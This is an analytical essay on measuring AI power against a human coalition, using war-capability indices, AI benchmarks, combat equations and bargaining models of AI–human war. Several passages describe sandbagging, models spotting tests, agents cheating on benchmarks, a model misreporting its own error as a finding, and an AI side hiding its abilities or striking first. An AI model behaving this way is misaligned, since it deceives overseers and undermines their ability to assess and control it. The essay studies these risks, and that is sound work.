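Most studies of war use the Composite Index of National Capability, or CINC. *The Balance of Power and War*, an online textbook chapter, lists its six components: military spending, military personnel, iron and steel production, energy consumption, total population and urban population. A country's score is the simple average of its shares of the world total for each component, so a country that held the entire world total of all six would score 1.

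To compare two countries, researchers usually divide one country's CINC score by the sum of both countries' scores. This *capability ratio* is the contest function f/(f + g), with the two scores as the strengths f and g.

The political scientist Michael Beckley argued in *The Power of Nations* (2018) that such totals overrate big, poor countries, which use up most of their output feeding and policing their people. Nineteenth-century China had many more people than Britain and a larger economy, yet it lost both Opium Wars. Beckley instead multiplies a country's GDP by its GDP per person to account for efficiency as well as size.

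The two methods can disagree about who is stronger. Imagine a world of two countries, in which A has 80% of the people, 75% of the soldiers, 70% of the city dwellers, 60% of the steel, 60% of the energy and 45% of the military spending:

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Population | 400 million | 100 million |
| GDP | $2 trillion | $1.5 trillion |
| GDP per person | $5,000 | $15,000 |
| CINC score | 0.65 | 0.35 |
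| Share of the two countries' total on Beckley's measure | 0.31 | 0.69 |

If these figures were used as the strengths in the contest function, A would win 65% of the time under CINC and 31% under Beckley's measure.

Neither index works for an AI side. An AI side that controlled no country and ran no steelworks would score zero on every CINC component except energy, so its score would be only 1/6 even if it used all the world's energy. Beckley's measure divides by the number of workers, which for AI depends partly on how the chips are used, since the same chips can run many slow copies or a tenth as many fast ones. Running the fast copies makes output per worker, and therefore the score, ten times as high.

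### Checking the standard index against real disputes

*Prediction, Proxies, and Power* (Carroll and Kenkel, 2019) tests how well the capability ratio predicts the outcomes of militarized disputes, in which one state threatens, displays or uses force against another. Either side can win such a dispute, or it can end in stalemate. The ratio predicted these outcomes barely better than random guessing.

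They then built a replacement, the Dispute Outcome Expectations score, from the same data. Instead of averaging the six components, they gave them separately to several machine-learning methods and combined the predictions. These methods learn rules from some of the disputes and keep the rules that also predict the others. The rules can give a component different weight for different pairs of countries. Steel might matter a great deal between two industrial powers and not at all between two poor neighbours, but an average always gives it a weight of one sixth. The score estimates how a dispute between any two countries would end.

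Carroll and Kenkel report that this score predicts outcomes an order of magnitude better than the ratio does, which shows how much information was lost in the plain average. Disputes may still be hard to predict, because the ratio's improvement over guessing was tiny. If the ratio removed 1% of a guesser's error, a score ten times as good would remove only 10%.

Skill, morale and leadership probably explain some of what remains, and counts of steel or soldiers don't include them. The military analyst Stephen Biddle sorted explanations of victory into those based on numbers, on technology and on how commanders use their forces. According to the Dupuy Institute's *Are There Only Three Ways of Assessing Military Power?* (2016), he considered none of them empirically proven. Nobody had found empirical support for the old rule that an attacker needs three times the defender's strength, or for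 Lanchester's equations. Those equations are the source of the squared group size in Gavrilets and colleagues' model of alliances.

The test may also somewhat understate the capability ratio's accuracy. Weak states usually give way to much stronger ones before a dispute begins, and those that resist may have an advantage the index doesn't measure, such as mountains or a powerful ally. The ratio might do better on pairs of countries chosen at random. But a human coalition would also choose when to fight, so the test on actual disputes is the relevant one.

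*The Balance of Power and War* treats the choice of index as less important. Its author compared many measures of national power and found them strongly correlated, so it concludes that switching between them is unlikely to change a study's results much. This is compatible with Carroll and Kenkel's finding. Most pairs of countries are very unequal, and every index will rank the United States above Luxembourg. The indices disagree about pairs that are nearly even, which by definition include any pair at a threshold.

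The choice of index can also reverse a conclusion. Carroll and Kenkel repeated a 2008 study by Reed and colleagues with the new score and found, contrary to the original, that conflict is always most likely when the state with the least benefits has most of the power. If this finding carried over to AI, the most worrying system would be a powerful one that gained little from the existing arrangement. Salib and Goldstein's case for giving AIs something to lose has the same implication.

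### Why nobody can learn the weights for AI

Carroll and Kenkel could improve on CINC's equal weights only because they had data from past disputes. No human coalition has fought an AI side, so there is no data to show how much a network takeover should count relative to a stock of spare transformers. Anyone who builds an index of AI power has to choose the weights by judgment, as CINC's designers did.

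A few conflicts would not settle the matter either. Suppose one index gives the human coalition a 60% chance of winning and another gives it 40%. Each human victory makes the first index 1.5 times as credible relative to the second. If the two started level, five human victories in a row would make the odds only 7.6 to 1 in favour of the first. If an AI victory were permanent, nobody would be able to add it to the data. People could study only their own wins, so the record would make the human side look stronger than it was.

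Researchers could fit weights to the outcomes of staged contests, such as attacks by teams of AI agents on networks with real defenders, or war games between the two sides with different handicaps. But those weights would describe only the staged contests. Chess players have centuries of games from which to value their pieces, yet the usual values did not predict that two bishops would help titotal far more than a rook.

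### Comparing AI with experts and their time

Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, proposed measuring AI by the amount of human effort it can outperform in the 2023 post *Clarifying and predicting AGI*. A system is a *t-AGI* if it outperforms most human experts on most cognitive tasks when the experts have time t per task. A *(t,n)-AGI* outperforms a group of n experts working together for time t.

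This is the general measure of AI that comes closest to what a conflict model needs, because it compares the system with a group. Ten experts who get in each other's way are easier to outperform, so the comparison already includes the human synergy coefficient.

Comparing an AI system with groups of human experts doesn't produce a single number. One system might match a hundred experts working for an hour, and another might match a single expert working for a month. The second replaces more hours of work, about 170 versus 100, but the first could be far more dangerous in a crisis that lasts an afternoon. Testing against large groups would also be very expensive, since a single task with 100 experts working for a month takes 17,000 hours of expert time.

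Even a complete set of results would not measure how a system performs against an opponent. A system that outperforms a hundred experts at designing a power grid might still fail to keep one running while a hundred experts try to shut it down. A system can also succeed at "most cognitive tasks" while failing at others, one of which could be indispensable.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes a measure something like Ngo's t with n fixed at one. METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to complete tasks mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to the human time. The agent's *time horizon* is the human time at which that chance is 50%. It measures how hard a task the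 agent can do. The agent is usually several times faster than a person on the tasks it completes.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues, 2025) put the time horizon of OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes. METR published its latest results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week. A 40-hour week is about 22 times o3's horizon. The time horizon now doubles roughly every 3.6 months, compared with every seven months from 2019 to early 2025.

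These long horizons are the least certain. METR warned that its previous set of tasks could not give reliable values above 16 hours, and the update adds much longer tasks. Long tasks are hard to calibrate because doing so requires paying a person to spend days on each. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that only five of 31 long tasks in the earlier set had measured human times, and the rest relied on estimates. Agents also cheat, and Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* notes that reviewers rejected at least 16% of runs scored as successes on tasks longer than eight hours.

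A 50% horizon can also hide how consistently a model fails at particular tasks. When METR tested GPT-5, whose horizon was a little over two hours, on tasks of about that length, it always succeeded at a third of them and always failed at another third. Its results varied only on the rest, so extra copies would have helped only there.

The biggest limitation is that METR's tasks are mostly self-contained, with success criteria that a program can check. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. For the November update it added some tasks that call for judgment, and the models did much worse on these. METR asked the models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models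 were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Data from inside AI companies also suggest that benchmarks overstate time horizons on real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with those that OpenAI and Google report for their own research work, at an 80% success rate. The extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as the reported ones for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google. The companies' tasks differ from METR's, and their timing methods may differ too, so some of the gap could come from these differences. But a conflict would surely resemble messy work inside a company more than a tidy test.

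METR's time horizon also leaves out the number of AI copies. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, so an AI side's time horizon is the same whether it has ten copies or ten million. A head count includes every copy but ignores how hard a task each can do.

### Indices that combine many tests

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from 41 benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score. Epoch AI calculates it with item response theory, a method that educational researchers developed to compare students who had taken different exams. Each model has a capability C. Each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope a, which determines how sharply scores rise with capability. A model's expected score on a benchmark is

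1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))).

A program fits C, D and a to all the known results. Two models with no test in common can still be compared if each shares one with a third model. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, uses the resulting scores to forecast progress and look for sudden accelerations.

The ECI formula is the contest function in another form, with the benchmark in place of the opponent. If f is e^(aC) and g is e^(aD), the expected score is f/(f + g). The ECI therefore measures a kind of strength, but only against tests, which do not respond as an opponent would.

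To convert a lead on the index into a chance of winning a conflict, we would need the slope that applies to conflicts, which can't be measured with any benchmark. Suppose one AI system is two points ahead of another. With a slope of 0.1 per point, the leading system is 1.2 times as strong and would win 55% of the time. With a slope of 0.5, it is 2.7 times as strong and would win 73% of the time.

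The scale would also need to include people. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, a post on the forum LessWrong, adds human results to the index but warns that placing people and AI on a single axis is questionable. Some tests are trivial for people and hard for AI models, so no single ranking of tests by difficulty fits both. The post tries four separate abilities instead, which brings back the problem of combining them into one number.

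Even among AI models, a single score hides differences in ability. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra an overall score of 166 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 164, but on software engineering alone Astra scores 164 and Fable 5.1 scores 167. The scores can also change when the models do not, because Epoch re-estimates them as new results arrive. Stewart's October newsletter lists Fable 5.1 at 166 rather than 164.

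Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index is simpler. It is a weighted average of scores on tests that the firm chooses, so it is easy to understand, but its results depend on which tests are included. A high score on one test can also offset a low score on another. Improvado's *GPT-6 Astra vs Claude Fable 5.1* reports that the two models tie on this index at 53 points. The two indices therefore rank the same pair of models differently, as CINC and Beckley's measure can for countries, and there is no record of conflicts to show which ranking is better.

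### A tie on the index and a gap at work

Epoch AI has compared its index with its own employees' standards. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes its October test, in which Epoch gave six models tasks its staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research, and graded the results against the requirements a human employee would have to meet. A score of 100% would mean Epoch could hand the task over to AI. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both averaged 65%, and Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work.

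Some of the mistakes would be serious in a conflict. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and allowed them so few tokens that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models. A commander who made the same kind of error would mistake a fault in their own equipment for something the enemy had done.

In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested the two models' successors, which roughly tie at the top of the ECI. On Epoch's work, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 averaged 82%. Neither met the employee standard on any task.

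The contest function shows how much a gap like this could matter. A score of 82% corresponds to odds of about 4.6 to 1, and 65% to about 1.9 to 1, so Fable 5.2 is about 2.5 times as strong against Epoch's requirements. If the same ratio held in a conflict with the ten people whose combined strength is 8, and the weaker model's strength was also 8, the people would have a 50% chance against the weaker model and a 29% chance against the stronger one, even though the index gives the two models equal scores.

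That ratio is unreliable because the gap is uncertain. The October round had only 11 tasks, so one model could lead by 18 points by perfectly completing two tasks that the other failed completely. The test also becomes harder as AI improves. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on its first try, and removing tasks that models can already do lowers their average scores.

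Still, the result is what we would expect from METR's findings on judgment. Developers can train models on problems with checkable answers, and most benchmarks consist of such problems. Two models can be equally good at these problems and differ a lot on other tasks.

### Whether a crude index is better than none

Defenders of these indices can reply that nobody has anything better. An index is public and shows a trend, and other people can repeat the calculation. The separate estimates it would replace are often private guesses that nobody can check or compare from year to year.

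A public number can show people that their predictions were wrong, which is harder if they predict only that AI will become "much more capable". *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* describes a prediction from early 2026 that the METR time horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance that it would exceed 40. Claude Opus 4.6 then reached about 12 hours, only two and a half months after its predecessor had reached five, and the post concludes that the prediction was too low. METR now reports a time horizon of about a work week, which is close to 40 hours.

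Indices are also valuable when companies keep the better evidence secret. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR found the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and thought AI had probably caused much of the acceleration. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, but outsiders could still see the trend in the scores.

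But measuring a trend requires more than a correct ranking. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has units of constant size, so a one-point gain can mean different amounts of improvement at different points on the scale. Suppose the best model's score rises from 130 to 140 in one year and to 160 in the next. Progress seems to have doubled in speed. If someone relabels the scale so that 160 becomes 150, every model keeps its rank and the acceleration disappears. Benchmarks can establish that newer models are better, but a claim that they are improving 1.9 times as fast depends on the scale.

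An index can also mislead when people try to raise the number itself. During China's Great Leap Forward in 1958, villagers melted down pots and tools in backyard furnaces and produced large amounts of nearly useless iron, which would have counted as an increase in national power if measured by tonnage. Similarly, AI developers sometimes train models for particular benchmarks, which raises their scores more than their general ability.

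The history of CINC is the strongest reason for caution. The index was public and repeatable, and scholars relied on it for decades before Carroll and Kenkel showed how poorly its standard ratio predicted dispute outcomes. They could show this because those outcomes were on record. An equally poor index of AI power could stay in use much longer, since only a conflict would expose it.

A coalition could sensibly use these indices to rank models and notice changes, but should not treat a score as a value of g. The trend also helps in judging how long any other estimate will stay useful. Steel output and population change slowly, so a three-year-old CINC score is usually still close, whereas the time horizon of the best AI models grows tenfold in a year if it doubles every 3.6 months.

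## Why an estimated threshold can be badly wrong

An estimate of the threshold can be wrong because it is out of date. But even with current, accurate figures for both sides' strength, an analyst could put the threshold in the wrong place by using the wrong formula to compare them.

### Ratios, differences and the exponent m

Consider a human coalition of strength 10 that faces an AI of strength x and wins with probability

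p = 10^m / (10^m + x^m).

The exponent m is smaller when luck matters more. Hirshleifer (1989) calls it the "mass effect parameter" in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*. Against an AI of strength 20, the coalition's chance of winning is 33% if m = 1 and 11% if m = 3.

A government that was content with even odds could ignore m. Few governments would be content with that if losing might be permanent, and at any other level of risk the threshold moves:

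| Chance of winning the coalition insists on | Highest acceptable AI strength, m = 1 | Highest acceptable AI strength, m = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.1 | 4.8 |
| 50% | 10 | 10 |
| 10% | 90 | 21 |

The exponent also affects who is willing to fight. The ten people with a combined strength of 8, who needed odds of two to one, would fight an AI of strength up to 4 if m = 1 and up to 6.3 if m = 3.

In this formula only the ratio of the strengths matters, so 10 against 20 is the same contest as 100 against 200. Hirshleifer points out that a side that commits nothing therefore loses everything as soon as its opponent commits anything. This implies that surrendering or staying at peace is never worthwhile, although people do both. He proposes a formula based on the *difference* between the strengths, which leaves a side that commits nothing some chance of winning. His formula has the same S-shaped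 curve that Epoch AI uses for its capabilities index.

Both formulas can give the coalition a 33% chance of winning when its strength is 10 and the AI side's is 20. If the strengths are 100 and 200, the ratio formula still gives 33%, but the difference formula gives about 0.1%. Hirshleifer expects the ratio formula to suit open battlefields where everyone is well informed, and the difference formula to suit conflicts with refuges, poor information and winners who tire. An AI side with hidden copies has a refuge, so the difference formula may be the better choice, but using it requires knowing how much one unit of strength changes the odds. Hwang, who compared the two formulas on battles from seventeenth-century Europe and the Second World War, notes that researchers have reached no consensus on which is more realistic.

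### What battles show about the value of numbers

The choice of formula also determines how much numbers count. During the First World War, the engineer Frederick Lanchester wrote equations for how two armies wear each other down. His *square law* applies when soldiers aim at individual enemies. A larger army then does more damage and spreads the damage it takes over more people, so an army's strength is the quality of its soldiers times the *square* of their number. *Mathematical models of intergroup conflicts* (2008) explains that an army facing twice its numbers has to be four times as effective to hold out. Offsetting a tenfold disadvantage in numbers takes a hundredfold advantage in quality.

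Under the *linear law*, soldiers fire into an area without aiming, so a larger army gives the enemy more to hit, which cancels one of its two advantages. Strength is then quality times number, so a tenfold advantage in quality offsets a tenfold disadvantage in numbers. According to *A Generalization of Lanchester's Model of Warfare* (2021), a few more soldiers can easily make up for poor skill under the square law but not under the linear one.

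The choice between these laws would greatly affect any estimate based on counting AI workers. Denain and colleagues' 90% interval for the number of AI workers OpenAI could run in 2025 was 400,000 to about 300 million, a factor of 750. The resulting uncertainty about strength is also a factor of 750 under the linear law, but more than half a million under the square law.

Researchers have not determined from battle records which law to use. The Dupuy Institute's *Lanchester equations have been weighed* (2016) lists nine tests on data the institute compiled. Outsiders carried out eight of them independently. None of the nine established the square law, and they gave little more support to the linear one. Lucas and Turkes (2004), in *Fitting Lanchester Equations to the Battles of Kursk and Ardennes*, found that none of the basic laws fitted the daily losses well or did consistently better than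 the others.

Lanchester's argument also implies that long-range weapons should have made numbers more valuable. The Dupuy Institute compared battles from 1600–1900 with battles from 1904–1991. It found no significant change in how the ratio of forces relates to the ratio of losses, and most of what it saw looked like noise.

*Putting the art before the force* (Pincombe, Pincombe and Pearce, 2010) reviews tests of the linear and square laws on the 1943 tank battle of Kursk. When Lucas and Dinges counted only the troops who were fighting each day, the linear law accounted for 62% of the variation in losses and the square law for 29%. Dividing the battle into phases, such as an attack on prepared defences or a withdrawal, raised both to about 80%. But predicting the average loss for each phase did just as well, so the laws added nothing once the phase was known.

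In the same records, Pincombe and colleagues found that each side's losses varied with its own numbers, not the enemy's. Commanders may have sent more troops where they expected heavy losses, but Pincombe and colleagues doubt that this explains the result. For most of the battle, the weight of small-arms ammunition the Germans fired each day was also unrelated to the number of German soldiers fighting. These records cover only two weeks of one battle, but they are a reason not to assume that a million agents would make ten times as many attacks as a hundred thousand.

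These tests all concern land armies, and software attacks may follow a different rule. But even with daily counts of troops, tanks and casualties, researchers could not determine the right exponent for force size, and nobody has comparable records for AI.

### How errors multiply

A value for g is usually a product. An analyst might multiply the number of AI copies by their speed, their skill, the share that would join the AI side and how well they work together. If each of these five estimates is accurate to within a factor of 3, each true value lies between one-third and three times its estimate.

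When an analyst multiplies five estimates, each known to within a factor of 3, independent errors partly cancel. On a logarithmic scale, the combined error is √5, or about 2.24, times as large as each individual error, so the product is known to within a factor of 3^2.24, or about 12. If all five estimates are off by a factor of 3 in the same direction, the product is wrong by a factor of 3⁵ = 243. Partly correlated errors fall in between, with a factor of about 70 if each pair has a correlation of 0.5.

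Errors in the factors seem likely to be related, because the estimates might all come from tests of the same few models. If a model deliberately underperformed in those tests, its measured skill, speed and teamwork would all be too low.

Even an error of up to a factor of 12 in either direction makes a forecast nearly useless. If the coalition's strength is 10 and the best estimate of g is also 10, then g could be anywhere from 0.83 to 120. At m = 1, the coalition's chance of winning is between 8% and 92%. At m = 3, it is between 0.06% and 99.9%, because an error in measuring strength matters more when strength is more decisive.

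Measuring one factor better helps only modestly unless that factor is much more uncertain than the others. When all five are equally uncertain, measuring one perfectly reduces the combined uncertainty only from a factor of 12 to a factor of 9. But suppose the analyst knows the share of AIs that would join the AI side only to within a factor of 30, and the other four factors to within a factor of 3. The combined uncertainty is then a factor of about 57. Measuring the other four perfectly would reduce it to 30, while measuring that share alone perfectly would reduce it to 9.

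### How quickly an estimate goes out of date

Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, report Epoch AI's measurements of the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. That cost has fallen about 13-fold a year. For example, the cost of answering a question from a PhD-level science test with 75% accuracy fell from 30 cents to 0.04 cents in under eighteen months.

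If an AI side is limited by its budget and is ten times too weak to win, a 13-fold yearly fall closes the gap in about 11 months. The rate varies a lot. It was 7- to 10-fold a year for games and 16- to 19-fold for mathematics, and costs fall fastest just after a model first reaches a given score. Other researchers have measured different prices and got different answers:

| What is getting cheaper | Yearly fall | Time to close a tenfold gap |
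|---|---|---|
| A benchmark score that AI has only just reached (Epoch AI) | 75-fold | 6 months |
| A given benchmark score, on average (Epoch AI) | 13-fold | 11 months |
| A benchmark score that AI reached two years ago (Epoch AI) | 4.7-fold | 18 months |
| Text from models of constant ability, at list prices (Zhu) | 1.7-fold | 4.5 years |

The last row comes from *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026), which covers January 2025 to July 2026. Zhu estimated how the price per token changed across the whole market, while Epoch tracked the cheapest model at any given time. An AI side would presumably use the cheapest model that could do the job, which is a reason to prefer Epoch's figure. But Epoch's benchmarks are puzzles and exam questions, and running a long operation against an opponent may not be getting cheaper at the same rate. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates that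 range from about 3-fold to 1,000-fold a year.

Zhu's work also shows how sensitive such rates are to the choice of tests. Removing six benchmarks that may have leaked into models' training data left the ranking almost unchanged, but it roughly halved the estimated fall in price under two of Zhu's three ways of handling measurement error. An analyst can therefore rank the models correctly and still be badly wrong about how soon one will cross a threshold.

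Budgets are growing as well. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026) estimates that spending on computing is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. If a budget grew fourfold a year while costs fell 13-fold a year, a tenfold gap would close in about seven months.

Coalitions also need time to act. The European Union's ban on Russian oil took effect 284 days after the invasion of Ukraine. At Epoch's average rate, the same money would buy about seven times as much AI performance after a delay that long.

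The human side can buy cheaper AI too, but that protects only part of its lead. For example, a coalition might have a strength of 10, with 8 from people and 2 from AI, against an AI side with a strength of 1. If both sides' AI becomes 13 times stronger, the coalition has 8 + 26 = 34 and the AI side has 13. The coalition's advantage falls from 10:1 to about 2.6:1, and further improvement would push it towards 2:1, the ratio between the two sides' AI.

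### Abilities that tests miss

A tester can record only what a model does in the test, and the model may be capable of more. One common reason is poor *elicitation*, meaning the tester has not found the instructions, software and computing budget that bring out the model's best work. In Booz Allen's hacking test, a cheap piece of software let weaker models catch up with Claude Mythos. The three instructions that Anthropic added in its simulated clinic made the team more than eight times as strong, as measured by the contest function, without any change to the model. The handicap chess programs improved even more once their developers trained them for the task.

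A model might also underperform deliberately, which researchers call *sandbagging*. In 2024 Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI models for deception, gave models an arithmetic test and let them find a document saying that a high score would lead developers to remove their arithmetic skills. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made many more mistakes than when a high score had no such consequence. The set-up was artificial, but it showed that a model could sandbag without anyone telling it to.

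To sandbag only during tests, a model has to recognize them. Needham and colleagues found in 2025 that the best models could tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use much better than chance, though not quite as well as people could. A tester therefore cannot assume that a model would behave the same way outside a test, although a model that recognizes a test will not necessarily hide anything.

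A low score is weaker evidence that a model is weak if the model may be sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming. Suppose a new model is equally likely to be strong or weak. Weak models always fail a test, and strong models that try their best pass it 90% of the time. If the model fails, the chance that it is strong drops from 50% to 9%. But if strong models sandbag half the time, that chance drops only to 35%. Repeating the test wouldn't help much if a model that sandbags once does so every time.

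One way testers can look for hidden ability is to train the model further on a few good examples of the skill. In another 2024 experiment, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues trained models to hide a skill unless the prompt contained a password, and this further training usually brought the skill back. The method works when people can supply good examples, which is harder for a skill that no person has.

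If models recognize that they are being tested, this may distort tests of loyalty even more than tests of ability. For example, if researchers instruct one model to break a rule and see whether the others report it, a model that recognizes the test has a strong reason to report the violation. The researchers could then overestimate how many AIs would side with people in a real conflict.

Some errors overstate AI's power relative to people's. Training for a benchmark, or cheating on it, can give a model a higher score than its performance against an opponent would justify. Estimates can also miss human abilities that haven't been tested. For example, nobody knows how well an electricity company would run its grid by hand, because few have had to.

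### When no ranking exists

Single-number measures assume that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A usually beats C. Some contests don't work that way. Suppose a conflict has three fronts, the stronger side wins each front, and whoever wins two fronts prevails:

| | Hacking | Physical work | Persuasion | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human coalition | 4 | 9 | 2 | 15 |
| AI system A | 3 | 5 | 7 | 15 |
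| AI system B | 8 | 1 | 6 | 15 |

The coalition beats A on hacking and physical work, A beats B on physical work and persuasion, and B beats the coalition on hacking and persuasion. Someone who had seen only the first two results would naturally but wrongly conclude that the coalition could beat B. No three strength scores, one for each side, can reproduce all three results, however carefully anyone measures them.

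Chance can hide or break such a cycle. If the probability of winning each front follows the basic contest function, the coalition has a 47% chance against A, and both A and B are more likely than the coalition to win when they face it. Whether a ranking exists can therefore depend on the value of m, which nobody knows.

Cycles also occur in practice. In 2022 Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program to exploit KataGo, one of the strongest programs for the board game Go. It won most of its games against KataGo, but a human amateur whom KataGo would easily beat could beat it. The following year an American amateur, Kellin Pelrine, learned a similar method and beat a top Go program in 14 of 15 games. Nobody could have predicted these results from an overall rating of the programs.

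An unknown weakness of this kind could help either side. People might find something that reliably confuses a much stronger AI, and an AI side might find an equivalent weakness in how governments make decisions. Theory offers limited guidance so far because, according to *Generalized Multidimensional Contests* (2026), contests on several fronts between unequal opponents remain little studied.

### How disagreement about the odds can cause a war

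Errors in estimating power can affect events as well as forecasts, because the two sides may act on them. In *Will AI and humanity go to war?*, Goldstein (2025) applies a standard political science model in which two sides bargain over a pot of resources. War destroys a fraction d of the pot, and the winner gets the rest.

If A wins with probability p, it can expect p(1 − d) from a war and will accept any deal that gives it at least that much. B can expect (1 − p)(1 − d), so it will let A have anything up to 1 − (1 − p)(1 − d). The possible deals therefore give A a share between

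p(1 − d) and 1 − (1 − p)(1 − d).

For the upper limit, Goldstein's text mistakenly gives B's expected payoff from war instead of the most that B would concede. The width of this range is d, whatever the odds. With even odds and d = 0.2, any split that gives A between 40% and 60% is better for both sides than fighting. Even a side with a 10% chance of winning can get a deal, though a poor one.

The argument assumes that the sides agree on p. If each side estimates its own chance of winning, a deal exists only if the two estimates add up to no more than 1/(1 − d), which is 1.25 when d = 0.2. If people think they have a 70% chance and the AI side thinks it has 60%, the total is 1.3. People will then demand at least 56% of the pot and the AI side at least 48%. These demands add up to 104% of the pot, so no deal can satisfy both.

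If each side underestimates the other by a factor of 2, that is enough to rule out a deal, and it is a small error compared with a factor of 12. Suppose both sides have a strength of 10, but each knows its own strength and believes that the other's is 5. Each then puts its chance of winning at 67%, and no deal is possible because the two estimates add up to 133%.

The sides could agree on every strength and still disagree about the formula. If the coalition's strength is 10 and the AI side's is 20, a coalition that believes m = 1 gives itself a 33% chance of winning, while an AI side that believes m = 3 gives itself 89%. These chances add up to 1.22, so a deal is just possible if war would destroy 20% of the pot (d = 0.2), but not if it would destroy only 15%.

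Goldstein thinks such disagreement is especially likely between people and AI. They have no earlier wars to learn from, they may analyze evidence in different ways, and test scores cannot be converted into chances of victory. Many people may also assume that AI will always be docile, and so treat their own victory as certain. With d = 0.2, peace would then require the AI side to put its own chance of winning at 25% or less. Both sides have a reason to bluff. An AI that hides its abilities to avoid restrictions could cause a war that neither side wants, because people who underestimate it will offer it too little.

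Gartzke (1999), in *War Is in the Error Term*, argues more generally that rational opponents can build whatever they both know about their relative power into a settlement, so wars between them come mostly from what they do not know. Because outsiders don't know these things either, he argues, researchers may be able to predict crises but will do little better than chance at predicting which crises become wars. On this view, a public estimate of the balance of power could help keep the peace even if it were imprecise, provided both sides believed it.

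Goldstein's other main concern is a shift in power, which can cause a war even when both sides agree on the odds of winning. A side that expects to weaken may prefer to fight now because it cannot trust its opponent to keep today's terms after the opponent grows stronger.

Suppose the coalition has a strength of 10 and the AI side 6.7, so people have a 60% chance of winning a war. If the AI side's strength rises sixfold, which would take a little over eight months at Epoch's average rate, that chance falls to 20%. Suppose also that the two sides are dividing ten years of output, at 1 unit a year, and that a war destroys a fifth of whatever remains. By fighting now, people can expect 0.6 × 8 = 4.8 units. If they wait a year, the AI side could expect 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the remaining nine units from a war, so it would never leave people more than 36%, or 3.24 units. Even if it also gave people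 all of the first year's output, they would get only 4.24 units. People therefore do better to attack now, and an AI side that foresees this has a reason to attack first.

Goldstein gives several reasons to expect such shifts, including sudden jumps in ability and the use of AI to improve AI. The writer Ramez Naam is sceptical of runaway self-improvement in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* (2026), but steady growth is enough for the calculation above. Some compromises would also change the balance. For example, an AI side that accepted an off switch would be weaker in every later negotiation.

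Gartzke doubts that shifting power causes many wars. If both sides could foresee how such a war would end, they could agree on that outcome and avoid the damage, and the rising side could compensate the other up front. If nothing could make a promise credible, the war would go on until one side could no longer fight, and that prospect should frighten both sides into a deal. This argument is more reassuring for two states that have dealt with each other for a century than for people facing an opponent that might have changed completely within a year.

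### Whether anyone needs a precise threshold

Some people think these errors hardly matter, because superintelligent AI would be far beyond any plausible threshold. Goldstein limits his analysis to AI with roughly human-level power, since a vastly stronger AI would have no more need to bargain than a person stepping on an anthill. If an AI side appeared to be 10,000 times as strong as the coalition, and this estimate was too high by a factor of 243, the AI side would still be 41 times as strong. At m = 1, the coalition would then have a 2% chance of winning.

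Rapid progress reduces how much an error in the threshold changes the estimated date when AI crosses it. If AI strength grows 13-fold a year, an error of a factor of 12 shifts that date by about a year, and an error of a factor of 243 shifts it by about two. Someone planning for the next twenty years could reasonably treat either error as minor.

But this argument holds only if AI's strength keeps growing in every way that matters. If winning requires physical work that AI cannot do, then a system with a strength of 10,000 in digital work and 1 in physical work has an effective strength of 1. No plausible error in the estimate of its digital strength changes that. Those who expect AI to be far past the threshold therefore have to rule out an indispensable ability that AI continues to lack, a much slower rate of progress, a weakness like KataGo's that people could exploit, and a division among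 AIs that leaves most of their strength on the human side.

Others think a precise estimate is unnecessary because people have such a large advantage. People own the data centres, deliver the fuel, make the spare parts and far outnumber any robots. An AI side would have to get past several obstacles, each of which might stop it. With four obstacles and an independent 30% chance of overcoming each, it would succeed less than 1% of the time. An analyst could be wrong about any one obstacle without changing the conclusion much.

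This argument is weakest where it assumes that the four obstacles are independent. If a single ability, such as persuading the right people, gets the AI side past all four, its chance of overcoming them all is 30%. People who rely on a wide margin must also rule out large hidden abilities and show that the resources they count would be available and stay on the human side. The margin also has to last. A hundredfold lead would disappear in less than two years at Epoch's average rate, and in about nine years at the rate Zhu estimates for token prices.

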